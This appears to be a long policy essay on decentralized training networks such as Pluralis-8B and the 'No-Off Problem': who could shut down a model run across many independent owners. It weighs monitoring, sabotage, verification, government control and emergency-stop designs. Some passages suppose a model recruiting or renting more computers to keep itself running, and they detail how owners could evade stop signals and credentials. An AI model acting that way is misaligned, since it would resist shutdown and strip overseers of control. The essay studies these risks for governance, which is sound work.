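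Long and colleagues propose that a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. The network would also keep public records of the model's performance so that outsiders could check its safety. Pluralis already does a little of this with a public dashboard that shows the loss and standard test results during training. Those figures help people judge how capable a model is, but they would not necessarily reveal a hidden danger. Outsiders could check less through joint monitoring than they could with released weights, because they would depend on the participants to run the right checks and report the results honestly.

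### Would owners refuse a profitable use?

Enforcing rules on use is harder still, because the people who would enforce them earn money from use. Long expects participants to require changes to meet agreed safety standards. But if votes were allocated by ownership, the largest suppliers of computing would decide. An owner who turned away a harmful but profitable customer would lose income, while less careful owners could keep earning. Owners do have some reason to be strict, because a reputation for harm could drive away ordinary customers and make the owners' credentials less valuable.

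A company faces the same temptation, but it can identify many of its customers, and a court or regulator can hold it responsible. In a network, responsibility would be spread among people who may not know one another. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators for contributing to Pluralis-8B and say they do not know many of them personally.

Most owners would also struggle to see what they were helping to do. Only the first stage receives a user's text, and only the last produces the reply. The nodes in between handle numbers, so their owners would have to rely on someone else to recognize a dangerous request.

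Long's condition that "many participants must agree" to a harmful use may be weaker than it sounds. A seven-stage model like Pluralis-8B needs only one working node in each stage, so seven cooperating nodes, one from each stage, would together hold the whole model and could run an altered version. Assigning nodes to stages at random makes such a group harder to assemble, but the group could still be far smaller than a majority.

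Users might not need to change the weights to misuse a model. Long's survey of earlier work includes Petals, a system for running models on shared computers. Petals lets people attach adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour but not its original weights. If a network accepted any adapter, someone could use one to weaken the model's safeguards. But requiring participants to approve each adapter would take away some of the freedom to innovate without permission that Long wants to preserve.

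Pluralis-8B offers no evidence of how owners would handle these choices, because Pluralis made the rules for the run. Pluralis decided who could join and could shut out any node by not renewing its permission.

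## The No-Off Problem and who could stop such a model

When one company runs a model, a few people can stop it by cutting power to the servers or disconnecting the data centres. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long points out that nobody has this ability when a model runs across a network. The model keeps running as long as enough computers stay online to hold all its stages, and each owner decides separately whether to stay.

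Long then considers a model persuasive enough to get people to add computers to the swarm. It would not need self-awareness or goals of its own. It might recruit because its alignment had failed or because its trainers had designed it to. A model might also be able to add computers without persuading anyone. Own Your Mind's *Distributed hardware, centralised control* (2026) reports that io.net, a service that rents out computing, now lets AI agents find and pay for chips "with no human in the loop". An agent with money could in principle rent nodes itself, although io.net still runs its platform centrally and could refuse.

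Owners also have a financial reason to stay. The more capable the model, the more they earn from it. A shutdown requires them to give up that income, and it requires newcomers to turn down the chance to replace them. Long does not mention that if demand stays the same as nodes leave, each remaining owner has more customers and can charge more, so every departure makes staying more attractive.

### How many nodes would have to leave

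Long writes that "all participants must agree" to withdraw within a short time for the model to stop. This is too strong a condition, because the model stops as soon as it loses every copy of any one stage. But random departures are unlikely to cause this until most of the swarm has left.

Suppose a model has 32 stages with ten copies of each, on 320 nodes. If each node has a 50 percent chance of leaving, the chance that every stage keeps at least one copy is:

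(1 − 0.5¹⁰)³² ≈ 97%

| Chance that each node leaves | Chance that the model survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 3% |
| 90% | About 1 in a million |

These figures assume that nobody replaces the nodes that leave. If the network can move nodes to depleted stages before any stage disappears, 32 nodes are enough to keep the model running, so at least 289 of the 320 would have to leave to stop it. A swarm of 32 would have about a tenth of the original capacity. That would cripple a training run, but a dangerous model could still answer some queries.

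Deliberate removal takes far fewer nodes. Someone who knew which ten computers held a particular stage could stop the model by disconnecting only those computers, about 3 percent of the swarm. They would have to be quick, because a spare computer could copy a whole middle stage in about two and a half minutes. Each middle stage of Pluralis-8B held about 29,000 megabits of weights, judging by the data that Avraham and colleagues report for each averaging round, and the run's minimum connection speed was 200 megabits a second.

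Unextractable weights would make such a removal harder to reverse. Nobody would have a complete backup, and scrambling would make old backups of a single stage useless once the neighbouring stages had changed. The owners might have to retrain the missing stage. Unextractability protects their income but also creates this weakness, which only someone who can reach every copy at once could exploit.

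Around step 40,000 of 60,000 in Pluralis-8B's training, many contributors left at the same time. The model's loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Pluralis's own machines stayed online, so this was an easier test than losing a random part of the whole swarm.

### Paying to spoil a training run

Long thinks outsiders might be able to stop a dangerous training run by joining it and contributing bad work. That would depend on how the network checks what its nodes do.

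Each node could send a proof that it did the calculation correctly. Producing and checking the proof would have to take much less computation than the calculation itself, and the proof would have to be small enough to send over a slow connection. Long found no method that achieved this for frontier models in 2024.

The other option is to spot-check work and destroy the deposits of nodes that get it wrong. Suppose a piece of work costs $1 and the network checks one piece in 100. Someone who fakes the work saves $1 each time but loses a deposit about once every 100 attempts, so a deposit above $100 makes cheating unprofitable. Long notes the drawback that honest contributors must lock up money as well as supply computing.

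Such a deposit deters people who want to save money, but it may not deter people who want to ruin the model. With a $100 deposit, a saboteur would lose an average of $1 per bad contribution, about what an honest contribution costs. Corrupting a tenth of the work in a $1 billion run would therefore cost about $100 million in lost deposits, which a government could afford.

Fewer than a tenth of the nodes might be enough to sabotage training. If nine nodes propose a correction of 1 and a tenth proposes 1,000, the average is 100.9. Long cites a proof that no method based on simple averaging can withstand even one dishonest participant who can send any number. Other methods discard extreme values, but researchers have found attacks that get past these too. Agora averages the copies of each stage, giving more weight to nodes that have processed more text, so it depends on keeping saboteurs out.

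A spoiled run might also recover. Avraham and colleagues trained a model of about one billion parameters while making some nodes repeatedly fail to complete the averaging. Learning slowed sharply when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected nodes took part, then picked up again once the faulty nodes were gone. Those nodes only withheld data, and sending false data could do more damage. But if a network can identify saboteurs and return to an earlier snapshot, they may have to keep paying and rejoining under new names.

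The larger problem is that anyone can use this method. Long calls such attacks economically irrational under normal circumstances, but a rival company might gain from ruining a harmless model. Contributors who risk their own money will want the network to prevent these attacks, which would also prevent their use in an emergency. If verification became nearly perfect and took few resources, Long says, the only way left to stop a model might be physical, such as disrupting communications infrastructure.

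Verification has improved since Long wrote. In 2025 the start-up Gensyn published Verde, a system in which several providers run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. The result is correct as long as at least one provider is honest. Gensyn also wrote software that fixes the order of the arithmetic, so honest results match exactly and a saboteur can no longer hide small changes among rounding errors.

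Verde requires at least two providers to do all the work, so it is not the cheap proof that Long describes. A network could save money by using Verde on only a sample of the work, but it would then rely on spot checks again, and a determined saboteur could still pay to get bad work through. For now, Long's trade-off remains, though duplicating all the work could remove the emergency option at roughly twice the computing cost.

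Sabotaging training also has no effect on a finished model, because its weights no longer change. Yet Long's conclusion defines the No-Off Problem as the difficulty of halting "a deployed model". Saboteurs could join the swarm and return wrong answers to users, but the original weights would remain on the honest nodes. His emergency measure works best before the model is finished, when people may not yet know that it is dangerous.

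### What governments could still control

Long considers sabotage and cutting cables but overlooks a middle option, ordinary law enforcement. A government could order data centres and internet providers to disconnect particular machines. The nodes in Agora need public internet addresses so that others can reach them, and they announce in shared records which stage they hold. Pluralis's monitoring program joins the network through the normal admission process to read those records. An investigator who gained admission could probably use them to identify every copy of one stage, though the machines might be in several countries.

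Many of the contributed machines might be in data centres. The Pluralis-8B run accepted mostly consumer graphics cards, but the median contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, which is typical of a server and far more than a home computer has. By late June 2026, the most common card was the L40S, a data-centre model, in 35 percent of the contributed nodes. A few hosting companies may therefore have been able to disconnect much of the swarm.

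Pluralis Research wants its network to survive this kind of intervention. If a jurisdiction suddenly revoked cloud computing contracts, the company says, training "should continue at reduced throughput rather than halt". It presents this as resilience for a public good. That resilience would protect a useful model from an arbitrary government, but it would also make it harder for a responsible government to stop a dangerous model.

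This situation worries supporters of compute governance. Clark observed in Import AI (2025) that much AI policy assumes only a few organizations can gather enough compute to train powerful systems. Kryś and colleagues fear that a true peer-to-peer network might lack the point of intervention that remains even when a model's weights are released. They cite Long as evidence that people in the field recognize the lack of an off switch but have no clear solution.

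Kryś and colleagues look for two kinds of central point: a single server through which a network synchronizes its model, and an organization that assigns the work and manages the machines. In 2025 they knew of no training system that had eliminated central points entirely. Networks that rent out computing for other purposes often keep them too. Own Your Mind scored 14 such networks on how decentralized their infrastructure was, giving them between 6 and 16 points out of 20. Ownership of the hardware was more often decentralized than control.

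The methods behind decentralized training could weaken other rules. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. To avoid them, a developer could split one run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Cloud companies might notice their customers' machines exchanging large amounts of data, but the parts of a run no longer need to communicate often. In one run that Kryś and colleagues describe, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Detecting a split run would probably require the cloud companies to share information.

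Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think such fears are overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even when they spread it across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Transformer adds that the situation may change as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because that method needs less communication between chips.

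Heim and Pilz are discussing companies with several data centres, but their point also applies to a network trying to train a frontier model. Such a network would probably need some of those companies to take part, and a government could order them to leave. The Decentralization Research Center found in October 2026 that frontier-scale training and chip manufacturing were still concentrated, so governments could also restrict the supply of new chips.

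These controls are much better at preventing training than at stopping a finished model. Training a frontier model takes very many chips for months, whereas running it takes only one working copy of each stage. If the large owners left after training, the smaller ones might still have enough machines to keep it online. Governments would therefore have the most control before a model was finished, which is also when Long's sabotage could work.

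### Who should have the power to stop a model

Long also questions whether governments should have this control. The largest countries regulate the companies that build frontier models, but most people who use those models live elsewhere and never chose those governments. He accepts that regulation may be reasonable within the country where a model was developed.

Long expects a large share of software to depend on frontier models, so anyone able to switch one off could threaten to disable schools or businesses in another country. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentration of power "the greatest risk" in AI and argues for spreading its capabilities widely. For someone who holds that view, an off switch that only a few people control is itself dangerous.

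This is a good argument for giving more countries a say in how the switch is used, but a weaker one for having no switch, because people in those countries did not choose the network's owners either. A dangerous model could also harm people who never used it and have no credentials to vote with. The "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher propose would be international, which answers part of Long's objection, though large countries might still dominate the body that controlled it.

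### The switch that Pluralis had

Pluralis controlled the off switch for Pluralis-8B. But the company's share of the computing was smaller than an early snapshot of its dashboard suggested. That snapshot, which showed Pluralis supplying 92 percent, dates from about the time the company first admitted outsiders, before most contributors had joined.

Figures from Avraham and colleagues suggest that Pluralis supplied about 56 percent of the swarm's computing power from steps 20,000 to 30,000. Pluralis had 24 machines in the first and last stages, each rated at about 504 teraFLOPS, and 20 more in the middle stages. If all 44 were equally powerful, they supplied about 22,200 of the swarm's 39,700 teraFLOPS. Avraham and colleagues don't give Pluralis's share for the whole run.

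Pluralis could have stopped the run by turning off the eight machines of the first stage, all of which it owned, however many contributors wanted to continue. Those machines supplied about a tenth of the swarm's computing power, so its control did not depend on having a majority. Pluralis could also have stopped renewing the contributors' credentials, after which other nodes would have refused to connect to them.

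Pluralis does not intend to keep this position. Avraham and colleagues say their goal is a protocol that works "with no central orchestration". Their compression method makes the first stage about as light to run as a middle one, so outsiders could eventually run it. The last stage needs more computing, but they expect the difference to matter less as models grow. If Pluralis succeeds, its existing off switch will disappear, and there will be no replacement unless someone deliberately builds one.

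### Building in an emergency stop

A basic remote stop is easy to build. While testing Agora, Avraham and colleagues shut down chosen nodes by connecting a temporary machine and writing a signal into the network's shared records. A working network could use the same method to stop every node at once. But Agora's code is public, so a node owner who wanted to keep earning could remove the code that obeys the signal.

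Expiring credentials would be harder to evade, because each node would need the others to accept it. The model would also stop unless someone kept renewing the owners' permission to run it, so the owners would no longer have to agree to stop it. But if enough owners changed their software to accept one another without credentials, they could keep running it.

A stronger design would copy what Pluralis did with the first stage. The network could give one stage to an independent organization, which could not run the model alone but could stop everyone else from running it. Changing the software would not get around this, because that stage's weights would still be missing. The owners could eventually train a substitute, so this might only delay them. An attack on that organization could also disable the model for everyone.

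Someone would still have to decide when to use the stop. Suppose nine people hold keys and the network needs five of them to approve each weekly renewal. Five refusals would stop the model. If renewal needed seven approvals, three refusals would be enough. That would make it easier to stop the model in an emergency, but also easier for a government or blackmailer to force a shutdown. The keyholders would need a quick way to examine evidence of danger, and owners would need some protection against a mistaken or corrupt decision.

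Leaving the choice to the owners would avoid an outside authority, but they would lose income by stopping. If their votes were weighted by the computing they supplied, Pluralis could have decided alone with its estimated 56 percent. An independent panel would have less financial interest in the outcome, though someone would have to appoint it. Any workable way to stop a model gives some group the kind of power Long wants to spread out, even if the group can only halt the model and not direct it.

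### The comparison Long does not make

Long does not weigh the No-Off Problem against the benefits he claims. A simple version of the comparison would look only at the chance of a catastrophe. Protocol Learning would lower that chance only if:

reduction in other risks > chance that a dangerous model arises × added chance that nobody can stop it in time

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose for illustration that a network has a 2 percent chance of producing a model that will cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it, and that decentralization makes a failure to stop it 50 percentage points more likely. Decentralization then adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. To lower the overall risk, its benefits (less concentrated power, public training and protected weights) would together have to reduce that chance by more than one point.

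Long also cannot assume that better engineering will remove the risk and leave the benefits, because each feature meant to provide those benefits also makes the model harder to stop. Independent ownership is meant to spread power, payment to attract enough computing to compete with the largest companies, and reliable verification to let strangers work together.
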